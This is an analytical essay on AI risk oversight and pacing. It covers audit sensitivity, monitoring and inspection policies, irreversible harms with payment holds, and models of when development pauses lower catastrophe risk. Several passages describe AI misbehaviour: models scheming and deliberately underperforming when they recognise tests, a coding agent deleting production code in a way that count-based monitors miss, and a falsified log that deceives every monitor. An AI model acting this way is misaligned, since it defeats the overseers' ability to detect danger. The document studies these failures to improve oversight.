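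If a system's true danger level y has passed a threshold y*, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is e^(−A), where A is their total sensitivity between y* and y. Bova and colleagues put the threshold at 5 and let the system rise to 10. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 0.5 and 2 per unit of danger. The less sensitive tests miss the crossing 8 percent of the time, and the more sensitive ones almost never do. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, the miss rates rise to 41 and 9 percent. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

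These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues concede that they can't yet infer r(y) from real evaluations. They advise dividing a testing budget between dangers near the current estimate and more severe ones. A developer that tests only for the threshold misses the trend towards it, and one that tests only near the current level falls further behind as systems improve. They also warn that a developer working to a deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives. In the audit example, a developer that dismisses the stronger audit's first flag pauses after a long wait instead of promptly.

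Some models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Bova and colleagues cite 2024 work by Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which models from several leading developers schemed in tests, including by deliberately underperforming on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This is evidence that the problem can occur, but the work doesn't measure how often it occurs in the models that have since replaced the ones tested.

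Even without a measured rate, the audit example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a dangerous system recognizes six audits in seven and behaves like a safe one in each of those. The audit then flags it 10 percent of the time instead of 40, which makes the stronger audit no better than the weaker one. A developer that doesn't know this will keep using the 40 percent figure. After a long series of clean audits, it will put the probability of danger at 1.7 percent when it should be close to 18 percent. If the system recognized every audit, the audits would provide no information about whether it was dangerous.

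More monitors don't necessarily help. Nagaraj and Lee consider N monitors whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r. Averaging their readings reduces the variance of the error to r + (1 − r)/N times that of one monitor. If r is 0.5, averaging five monitors reduces the variance less than averaging two independent ones would, and no number of monitors can reduce it more than two independent ones. Errors could be correlated if all the monitors read the same activity log, since anyone who falsified the log would deceive them all.

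Some changes don't affect anything the monitors measure. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, and none checks what those operations affect. If the agent switches from deleting scratch files to deleting production code at the same rate, the monitors show no change. Adding more counters wouldn't reveal this change, so the developer needs a monitor that checks the target of each operation.

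### Stopping to inspect

An audit flag is inconclusive, but the developer can spend resources on better evidence. Operations researchers have studied this choice for machines whose condition the owner can't see directly. The general framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which a decision-maker acts on its belief about a hidden, changing state. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) uses this framework to bring together models of quality control, machine maintenance, internal auditing and optimal stopping.

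In *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration* (1968 report; journal article 1971), Ross considered a production process that is either good or bad. Each period, a good process turns bad with probability λ. The owner has three choices.

| Ross's action | What it does | Nearest equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Produce | Costs C if the process is bad, but the owner doesn't see the cost | Keep the system deployed |
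| Inspect | Costs I and reveals the true state while production continues | Investigate thoroughly, with or without a pause |
| Revise | Costs R, stops production for one period and restores the good state | Patch or rebuild |

With V(p) for the lowest expected cost from belief p, B for the discount factor and p′ = p + λ(1 − p) for next period's belief when no evidence arrives, the owner picks the smallest of three totals:

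- Produce: C × p + B × V(p′)
- Inspect: I + B × [p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(λ)]
- Revise: R + B × V(λ)

Ross proved that the best policy can require two separate ranges of belief in which the owner produces without inspecting, one below the range for inspecting and the other between inspecting and revising. In his example, C is 4, I is 6, R is 10, λ is 10 percent, and eight periods remain with almost no discounting. The owner should produce below a belief of 40.4 percent, inspect up to 48.9 percent, produce again up to 52.1 percent, and revise above that.

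In the narrow second production range, the owner runs the process for one more period and revises it in the next. Inspection is poor value there because the revision is so close. Girshick and Rubin claimed in 1952 that three regions are always enough, but Ross credits Howard Taylor with the first counterexample. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* later showed that four regions are enough for a more general deteriorating process, under certain conditions on how the process decays.

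Ross's factory keeps running while the owner inspects it, so his inspection isn't quite a pause. An AI developer can often keep its system running too, by inspecting a copy of the model. But with the payoffs above, it should do so only if its belief that the system is unsafe is below the break-even point of 9.1 percent. After one flag from the stronger audit the belief is 20 percent, so the developer should pause deployment and inspect. If a conclusive inspection takes one week, a safe system returns to service at least two weeks sooner than if the developer waited for three clean audits. That saves at least 20 with a probability of 80 percent, so the inspection is worth about 16 even before counting the benefit of finding a real fault.

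With the weaker audit, a developer can justify restarting a paused system only after inspecting or repairing it. Two flags raise the belief to 13 percent, and after that it keeps rising even if every later audit is clean.

Ross also derived the cost above which revision is never worthwhile. Without discounting, this limit is R = C/λ, because a revised process stays good for 1/λ periods on average and saves C in each. In his model, the owner cannot shut the factory. A developer that can leave its system switched off gains only the restored service by repairing it. In the audit example, that service is worth 10 a week for an average of 100 weeks, so the developer should pay at most 1,000 for a repair.

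Two of Ross's assumptions are too optimistic for AI. The first is that inspection always reveals the true state, whereas inspecting an AI model can miss the same dangers as the audits. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* allows for imperfect observations during both production and inspection, and gives conditions under which the best policy is still simple. Ross also assumes that revision always works, but a patch may remove only the visible symptom.

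Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, note that hours to weeks often pass between noticing that a model has become unreliable and deploying a corrected one. For this interval, they analyze a partial withdrawal in which the system passes its riskier cases to human reviewers. The system should pass on more cases when it is less reliable, and fewer when the reviewers have a backlog. Beyond a certain combination of workload and unreliability, no policy can keep the system safe without the queue growing endlessly, so the developer has to reduce the workload or hire more reviewers. Wang and Rachev assume that the operator can see when reliability has fallen, whereas the developer in the audit example has to infer this.

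### Harm that finishes before anyone can react

Detection is useful only if the developer can still act on it. Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with a trading agent that starts building up risky positions and would breach its debt limit in 20 seconds. Monitors that check every tenth of a second detect the change in about 3.5 seconds on average, and the controls take another 0.05 seconds to work. If the monitors check every 30 seconds, the formula behind that average gives a detection time of more than 17 minutes, long after the breach, even if each check is just as accurate.

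Other harms have no build-up for monitors to detect. It may be impossible to reverse a payment that has gone through or restore a database that an agent has erased. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under their assumptions, monitoring can't reduce the probability of such an event, however many monitors there are, however often they check and however much authority they have. The probability depends only on the hazard rate. At the earlier rate of 0.01 a month, it stays at 11 percent a year.

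The proof is short because the assumptions do most of the work:

- The harmful act is instantaneous, with no interval between its start and the point at which it is irreversible.
- Its hazard rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent.
- Nothing the controllers do while the agent is running changes the hazard rate, or the chance that the agent starts to misbehave.
- The hazard rate is constant. (If it varies with the agent's behaviour, the result is still the same for every monitoring policy, but the guaranteed minimum probability depends on the lowest hazard rate.)

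The third assumption is the most questionable. Nagaraj and Lee defend it by arguing that a halt helps only if it comes before the act, and that the controllers learn of the act only when it happens. This is convincing if there are no earlier signs of danger. But the run-time measures they list include revoking an agent's permissions, and an agent that has lost permission to make payments can't later make a harmful one.

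Suppose the system in the audit example poses no hazard while safe but has a 1 percent chance each week of committing an irreversible act once it turns dangerous. If a pause ends the hazard, a dangerous system has about a 2.5 percent chance of committing the act before the pause with the stronger audit and 8 percent with the weaker one. Without a pause, the chance would be 41 percent within a year. Monitoring can't interrupt an instantaneous act, but it can prevent later ones if the system shows signs of danger first. Nagaraj and Lee's result is best read as a warning about acts that come without such signs.

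Nagaraj and Lee propose making irreversible acts take longer. A bank can hold a payment before settling it, and a software company can require a second person to confirm a deletion. If the delay is longer than the time needed to detect a problem and react, the act becomes almost as controllable as a reversible one. They classify such delays as prevention because the developer has to build them in before the agent runs.

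Suppose that reviewers need two hours on average to catch a harmful action, with the same chance of catching it in each minute they look. A two-hour hold would stop 63 percent of harmful actions and lower the yearly probability from 11 percent to 4.3 percent. A six-hour hold would stop 95 percent and lower it to 0.6 percent. If the reviewers fail to recognize one harmful action in ten however long they look, no hold can bring the yearly probability below about 1.2 percent.

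Delaying an agent's actions slows down legitimate work, so holds suit rare and serious actions better than routine ones. A hold works only on actions that pass through a checkpoint the developer controls, so it offers no protection if the agent can reach the same bank account or database by another route.

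## When a development pause lowers risk

Pausing development delays the next model but doesn't by itself make it safer. Whether a pause lowers the probability of catastrophe depends on how fast safety research advances in the meantime and how dangerous it is to wait. The delay in benefits is a separate consideration.

### Waiting for a safer system

Suppose a lab could deploy a superintelligent system today. If the deployment goes well, the system will protect humanity from every other existential threat, and if it goes badly, the result is a catastrophe. Let q be the probability that it would go well, and b the yearly hazard from other threats, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. With S for the probability of surviving until the deployment, the chance of a good outcome is S × q. Waiting raises q, because researchers make the system safer, but it also lowers S. The product keeps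 rising as long as

q′/q > b

where q′ is the yearly increase in q. So the lab should wait while the proportional gain in the chance of a safe deployment exceeds the background hazard. Gan credits this weighing of safety against exposure to Damon Binder (2021) and Nick Bostrom (2026).

Suppose the deployment risk falls by 10 percent a year and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Waiting lowers total risk until the deployment risk reaches about 1 percent, so a lab whose system carries a 20 percent risk today should wait roughly 30 years. If the background hazard is 1 percent a year, the lab should deploy when the risk reaches about 9 percent, after about eight years. A government that fears for its own survival might act on the higher hazard even if humanity as a whole faces the lower one.

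Because the background hazard never disappears in this model, waiting forever is fatal, and at some point any remaining deployment risk is worth taking. The model also treats deployment as a single event, whereas a real lab moves through many AI systems, and those it already runs add to the danger while it waits.

### Risk from time and risk from progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled technology that keeps advancing instead of a single deployment. If all the hazard is state hazard, moving twice as fast between two levels of technology halves the hazard incurred along the way, even if the later level is more dangerous. In one of their examples, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year and rising, and jumping ten years ahead on the technological path increases civilization's chance of long-run survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent.

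In the newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, infers that a pause only lengthens exposure when danger already exists. This goes further than the paper. In the passage 2PM quotes, faster growth adds to the risk of experiments if ζ, the exponent on speed in the hazard formula, is above 1.

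The result for state hazard also assumes that every technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A/(1 + t)². Here A is the level of dangerous technology, and the divisor represents safety tools that improve over time regardless of A. If A stays at 1, the cumulative hazard over all future time is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 percent. If A grows with the square root of 1 + t, the chance of survival is 14 percent. If A grows as fast as 1 + t, catastrophe is certain.

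A development pause resembles the counterexample if safety research continues while capabilities stop advancing. It resembles the general slowdown if safety research stops too, or if researchers can learn little without stronger models to study. Which case applies depends on how productive safety research is during the pause, and the distinction between state and step hazard doesn't determine that.

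### What a month is worth

Gan models the period between two milestones, which he takes from the AI Futures Project. It starts with the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In between, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The hazard rate at any date is

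(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the current model's state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause reduces speed to zero but leaves h.

Suppose the lab stops capability research for a month and afterwards follows exactly the path it would have followed anyway, one month late. Let m be the safety knowledge gained in that month, A the cumulative hazard that still lay ahead, and w the hazard of standing still for a month. The new knowledge removes about m × A from the later hazard, so the value of the month, in cumulative hazard saved, is

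mA − w

At full speed, the whole period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, so A is 1.386 at the start. Gan's lab spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, so m is 0.086 and each month removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The first model is fairly safe, with a w of 0.002. The value of a month is therefore 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117.

Later months of the same pause reduce the cumulative hazard less, because earlier months have already lowered the monthly hazard. Twelve months lower it by about 0.875, as much as 7.48 months would at the initial rate. This leaves a cumulative hazard of 0.511, so the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent instead of 75 percent.

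That 40 percent is an input to the calculation, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which offers both the 75 and the 40 percent "for the sake of example". There, 40 percent is the risk that might remain if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, with no growth in computing power, and chose m so that the pause would leave 40 percent. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60 percent, the same equation would have given an m of about 0.037, less than half Gan's value.

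The finding that an early pause lowers risk is more reliable than the estimate of how much it does. A pause lowers risk whenever m is greater than w/A, where w is the monthly hazard of standing still and A is the cumulative hazard ahead. At the start, w/A is about 0.0017, so safety research with 2 percent of the fitted productivity would be enough. By month 17, Gan's formulas put w at 0.183 and A at only 0.66, so m would have to be above 0.277. His lab can't exceed 0.236 even if it uses all its computing power for safety research.

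In this model a pause that is worth starting is also worth prolonging, because new knowledge lowers the hazard of standing still in the same proportion as the hazard ahead, and the balance between them never changes. For a given start, the length that minimizes risk is therefore either zero or the longest anyone will allow. This result comes from leaving out dangers that AI safety research can't reduce. If such a background hazard, b, continues until the lab finishes, the best pause ends when

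e^(−m × months) = b/(mA − w)

That is after about seven years if the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, and after about 29 months if it is 1 percent a month.

### Early or late

If safety research is equally productive throughout, a one-month pause is worth more early than late. Its value is 0.117 at the start, about 0.088 at month 12 and 0.039 at month 15, and it turns negative just before month 16. The value falls because, as capability advances, the model on hold becomes more dangerous and new safety knowledge has less remaining hazard to prevent. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the hazard from full-speed development falls in the last three months.

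The value of a pause also depends on how the lab uses the freed computing power. If it all goes to safety research, the lab learns 2.16 times as fast as usual and the first month is worth 0.255. If all the lab's computing power serves customers, the lab learns at half the usual speed, because Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power. The first month is then worth about 0.057.

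The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early. It argues that going too fast is riskier then, and that extra time is more valuable because smarter AI systems can help with alignment research and governance. Gan tested this by letting research become more productive as capability rises and letting old knowledge lose value when applied to stronger models. The table gives his results for a 12-month pause in which the freed computing power goes to safety research.

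| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | 100% | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

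Waiting for better research isn't worthwhile by itself. If the knowledge lasts, an immediate pause removes 89 percent of the later hazard, so better timing can remove little more. Capability also rises slowly at first in this scenario, and after nine months research is only about a fifth more productive. Fading knowledge alone moves the best date by two months and improves the result by 0.03 points. Waiting makes a real difference only when research improves and knowledge fades, and even then waiting nine months gains about 3 points. That gain grows to about 6 points if the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18.

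Safety knowledge would become less useful if, for example, a method for detecting deception in today's models failed on their successors. Nobody has measured how much of it would still apply to later models.

A plan to pause later may also never be carried out. The AI Futures Project warns that a government may change its mind, or that developers may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that one has arrived. Its members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, for which their median dates range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about beginning now, which some think is clearly good in expectation and others think is neutral or weakly good.

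### Pausing without learning

If nobody learns anything during a pause, m is zero, and if the lab then resumes the same path, the pause has only added exposure, w for each month. But the lab may keep acquiring chips while it waits, which would let it spend less time at each of the dangerous later levels when it resumes.

In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used. After a 12-month pause at the start, the lab therefore works twice as fast as when it stopped. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but faster progress afterwards reduces it by 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points, even though the lab has learned nothing about safety, and the final milestone arrives only 5.2 months late. Starting the same pause after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the lab then spends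 a year with a much more dangerous model. If the pause starts at month 15, the increase is 7.7 percentage points.

The net saving of 0.17 relies on Gan's assumption that total step hazard doesn't depend on speed (ζ = 1). If ζ were 2 and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the faster catch-up would add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the pause saves, and the pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points. The added hazard equals the saving when ζ is about 1.65.

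A *compute overhang* is computing power that accumulates during a pause and then speeds up development. Some see it as a reason to be cautious about pausing. The AI Futures Project warns that an overhang could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves, and it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" as a safeguard for long agreements. It worries less about domestic pauses, which it expects to last a year or so at most. Bostrom also lists an overhang among the ways a pause can backfire.

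Spare chips therefore lower risk in Gan's scenario but raise it in these warnings. Points of disagreement include the value of ζ and whether the chips would exist at all. Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules, but investors might buy fewer chips for a lab that can't use them to train models. That would shrink both the overhang and the saving that Gan finds. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could stockpile training data as well as chips during a pause, and that people would continue to make models cheaper to run.

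A regulator could avoid the sudden acceleration by limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research after the pause. The lab would then resume at its old pace, and a pause that produced no safety knowledge would again only add exposure. The limit makes sense only if the pause, or the spare computing power after it, produces such knowledge.

In Gan's scenario, slowing down without learning anything is worse than stopping early. Permanently cutting the share of capability research makes the lab spend longer at every capability level, including the dangerous ones at the end. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the share from 50 to 7.7 percent raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

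### What a regulator can promise

The AI Futures Project offers four options for pacing American developers, which it worked out in about a week and calls tentative:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes.
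3. A rule that companies may use AI in their own AI research only if it finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months.
4. A cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, as estimated by outside assessors.

The paper recommends starting with the simplest measures and treats the risk cap as the ideal, though it describes a risk of 1 percent a month as enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

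Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both such a cap and a limit on delay. His *risk ceiling* is a maximum hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for all companies combined, or about 0.016 each if there are three. Under his deadline, no capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the lead over a rival, since the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

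A regulator has to make both promises without knowing safety productivity. Gan derives the lowest productivity at which both could hold.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab needs enough knowledge to cut it by that factor, which is ln 57, or about 4.05. That is 5.8 halvings.
2. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power on safety research, the lab gains 0.236 a month. It needs at least 17.2 months.
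3. The deadline allows 30 months, made up of the 18 at full speed and the 12 of permitted delay.
4. The required productivity is therefore at least 17.2/30, or 0.57 of the fitted value.

If a regulator can't rule out a productivity below 0.57, it can't guarantee both promises under any rule. The true threshold may be higher, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the final model.

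Gan constructs a policy he calls *learn-then-replay* to find a high enough productivity. For the first 12 months, the lab puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so the lab can then follow the original full-speed path with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The lab puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research until it reaches the final milestone in month 30.

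This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It requires a knowledge level of 4.74, compared with 4.05 in the minimum calculation, because the last step of development carries its own hazard. At 0.69, the year of learning supplies 1.96 of this and the 18 months of development supply 2.78. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that productivity and 2 percent at the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody knows whether any policy fulfills both promises.

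The gap depends on knowledge remaining useful. If half of it is lost by the time the final model is built, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07. The minimum falls to 0.49, but only because Gan also lowers the underlying danger in that case to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. The regulator would have to be sure that research is more productive than the fitted value, and that value is a guess.

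Learn-then-replay loses 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but computing power doubles every six months, so most of the five-year value comes near the end. Over two years the loss is 100 percent. If full-speed development takes 36 months, customers wait 48 months and the five-year loss rises to 43 percent.

Keeping the promise leads to a smaller loss when the regulator knows more about safety productivity. If the regulator can rule out safety productivity below the fitted value, the lab needs only 7.5 months of learning and can serve customers during development. The five-year loss then falls to 4.1 percent, but the chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity rises from 2 percent to 8 percent.

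A 12-month pause followed by ordinary development greatly lowers the total risk but doesn't keep the hazard below the ceiling. If the freed computing power goes to safety research, the pause would have to last 17.2 months to keep it there (the same figure as earlier, by coincidence). At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling at about month 13, and a pause that starts after that is too late to meet the limit.

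Keeping the monthly hazard at or below the ceiling doesn't guarantee a low total risk either. Holding it at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end. A regulator could limit cumulative hazard instead, though the lab would still need time to produce the knowledge.

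### Fixing computing shares instead

If a regulator sets a minimum share of computing power for safety research, it can promise development dates but not a level of risk. How well the safety research works affects the risk but not the dates, which depend on how much computing power goes to capability research. With a ceiling on the hazard, the regulator can instead promise a level of hazard, but the length of the delay varies.

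The table compares the two rules in Gan's scenario. The minimum shares leave 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety research. Under the ceiling, the lab slows down just enough to stay within the limit and moves the freed computing power to safety research.

| Safety productivity, relative to the fitted value | Longest delay under the ceiling | Change in risk under the ceiling | Longest delay under fixed shares | Change in risk under fixed shares |
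|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | −10.5 points | 12 months | −58.6 points |
| ½ | 25 months | +6.6 points | 12 months | −34.7 points |
| ¼ | 52 months | +20.1 points | 12 months | −15.3 points |

The ceiling can raise the total risk because the lab keeps running a dangerous model for longer. This result depends on Gan adjusting the underlying danger in each row so that the risk at full speed stays at 75 percent. If he leaves the danger unchanged and halves productivity, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. The delay is then 33 months, so the deadline fails either way.

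For the same year of delay, the fixed shares leave a risk of about 16 percent at the fitted productivity, compared with 64.5 percent under the ceiling. This challenges one reason the AI Futures Project prefers the risk cap, which is that fixed shares cause most of their delay at low capability levels. In Gan's scenario, early delay helps because the knowledge it produces makes all later development safer. The ceiling has no effect until month 13, when most of the chance to learn has passed.

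The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cap, because the lab in Gan's model can respond to it only by slowing down and doing more safety research. The AI Futures Project expects a cap to encourage other measures as well, such as safer but less efficient designs, closer monitoring and the withdrawal of a model that misbehaves. The cap also does better than fixed shares in two of the ten versions of safety research that Gan tried. Research productivity triples as capability rises in one version and grows with computing power in the other. Across all ten, fixed shares lower the risk by between 15 and 71 points, while the cap's effect ranges from raising it by 24 points to lowering it by 74.

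A rule that requires safety research needs a way to tell which research counts. That is hard for a regulator, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish what they do with the safety share. A company that used it for capability research would pay for all of that research, and its competitors would benefit too. But companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

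### How much depends on the inputs

Gan's study is a working paper, and its main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments. He added some of his own, such as how fast research speeds up and how the hazard is spread over the period. He calls the results illustrations of what those judgments imply. The general formulas don't depend on the judgments, but every figure quoted from the scenario does, including 0.57, 0.69 and 13 percent.

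Many people would put the full-speed risk well below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario at 25, 10 and 5 percent and got the same two productivity limits, 0.57 and 0.69, each time.

This test is less reassuring than it seems, because its assumptions meant the limits could hardly have changed. Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the danger, to 0.0018 a month in the 5 percent case, so the final model still needs the same number of halvings. He also assumes that a pause removes the same proportion of the hazard.

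Pausing reduces risk by fewer percentage points when the initial risk is lower. By the same proportions, the 12-month pause that cuts a 75 percent risk to 40 percent would cut a 5 percent risk to about 1.9 percent, a fall of about 3 points instead of 35. If the regulator kept the original ceiling of 0.0492 a month in the 5 percent case, the final model would need only about one halving, and the minimum productivity would drop from 0.57 to about 0.11 of the fitted value. The two promises are therefore harder to keep when the ceiling is stricter relative to the danger, and people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about how strict the ceiling is.

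## What delay costs: discounting and whose losses count

The lab whose finished system carried a 20 percent risk of catastrophe was right to wait roughly 30 years, given a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. But many people who could have benefited from the system would die in those 30 years. If the lab counts their deaths the same way as deaths in a catastrophe, the best wait drops to about eight months.

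### Four reasons to discount

A discount rate can reflect any of four reasons for giving later benefits less weight. The yearly rates in the table are illustrative.

| Reason | Yearly rate | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0 to 3% | Everything, if the planner accepts it at all |
| Rising wealth | 4% | Money and goods, but not years of life |
| The person may die before the benefit arrives | 2.5% | Benefits to people alive now |
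| Civilization may end before the benefit arrives | 0.1% | Benefits to anyone |

The discount rate for rising wealth is the growth rate times γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With 2 percent growth and a γ of 2, the rate is 4 percent. Discounting this way makes sense for money, because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but not for lives, because living in a richer society doesn't make anyone's life less valuable. At 4 percent, a death in 50 years would count about a seventh as much as a death today.

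The 2.5 percent is the yearly chance of dying for someone who can expect to live 40 more years, if that chance stays constant. A planner who already counts deaths during a delay should leave the 2.5 percent out of the discount rate to avoid counting those deaths twice.

A higher discount rate can favour either release or delay, depending on whether the benefit or the harm comes first. Suppose a release brings benefits of 4 a year for 20 years, followed by an expected loss of 100. Without discounting, the loss exceeds the benefits by 20. At 5 percent a year, the benefits are worth 51 today and the loss only 38, so the release looks worthwhile. Suppose instead that the release brings an expected loss of 50 on the first day and then benefits of 1 a year for a century. Without discounting, the benefits exceed the loss by 50. At 5 percent, the benefits are worth only 20, less than the loss, so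 the developer should hold the system back. A system that might kill people soon after launch, but would otherwise help them for centuries, fits the second case.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as it runs, and it has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years, T, to run it before switching it off for good. If consumption per person starts at 1, the planner maximizes the chance of survival times the utility of the final level of consumption, c:

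e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = e^(gT)

The utility function is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

When γ is 1, the last term becomes ln c. The constant ū represents the value of being alive at all. Jones sets it so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, in line with American surveys.

The planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the yearly growth in consumption from AI and δ is the yearly probability that AI causes people to lose everything they have. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, the threshold is ten times a year's consumption.

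| γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (start = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is.

The results depend so heavily on γ because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, utility starts at 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. When γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, so a planner offered infinite wealth should accept almost any risk short of certain extinction.

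This changes if AI also lengthens life. Jones also considers a single choice between deploying AI permanently, at a one-time risk, and never deploying it. Suppose AI would cut the yearly chance of dying from 1 to 0.5 percent, and people discount their own future at 1 percent a year. The discounted length of a life then rises from 1/0.02 = 50 years to about 1/0.015 = 67 years. A planner should accept a risk of about 25 percent for that gain, even when γ is 3. Extra consumption matters less as people get richer, but in this model each extra year of life is worth as much as any other, apart from discounting.

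### Pauses in the growth model

The simple model is static, according to Markus Academy's (2023) summary of a talk by Jones. The planner takes all the risk and receives all the growth at once, so the discount rate has no effect and the model cannot include a pause. In a 2024 extension, Tom Houlden spread the risk over time and let consumption grow by 2 percent a year without AI. With γ close to 1, growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best period for running the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

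The result now depends on the discount rate. The 15 years assume a rate of 5 percent, and at 1 percent the same equations give a period of zero. A planner with a low discount rate gives more weight to the prosperity that would come without AI, and extinction would destroy all of it.

Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming the AI would bring 30 percent growth. The pause was worthwhile only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. At best it raised the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and in other cases it reduced that value by around 0.4 percent.

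When Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, with each year of pause cutting the risk by about 10 percent, his original table gave pauses of 5 and 13 years at the lowest γ. The longer pause was at the lower discount rate. In other cases the table gave no pause. In August 2025 he announced an error in this table. His code had returned choices that were better than nearby ones but not the best overall, and the corrected code gives non-zero pauses where the table had none. He left the original table in place, so readers can easily miss the correction.

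With a γ of 2, the same equations give a best pause of about two and a half years at a discount rate of 5 percent and about 24 years at 1 percent. Houlden's original conclusion that strongly diminishing returns rule out a pause therefore doesn't hold in his own model.

### Paying for safety with money

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its estimates on the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk lies within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on safety, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones examined, at least 1 percent a year was justified, even giving no weight to future generations.

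By the same valuation, a pause that reduced GDP by 5 percent for a year would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by 0.05 percentage points. But that counts only lost output. If AI would also have halved a 1 percent yearly death rate, a year's delay raises each person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points. The pause then has to lower the risk by at least another 0.5 points, about ten times the reduction needed to justify the lost output alone.

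### Superintelligence as surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centers on these ordinary deaths. Bostrom compares launching a superintelligent system to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* perspective would also count the interests of everyone who might be born later.

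His simplest test compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

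(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

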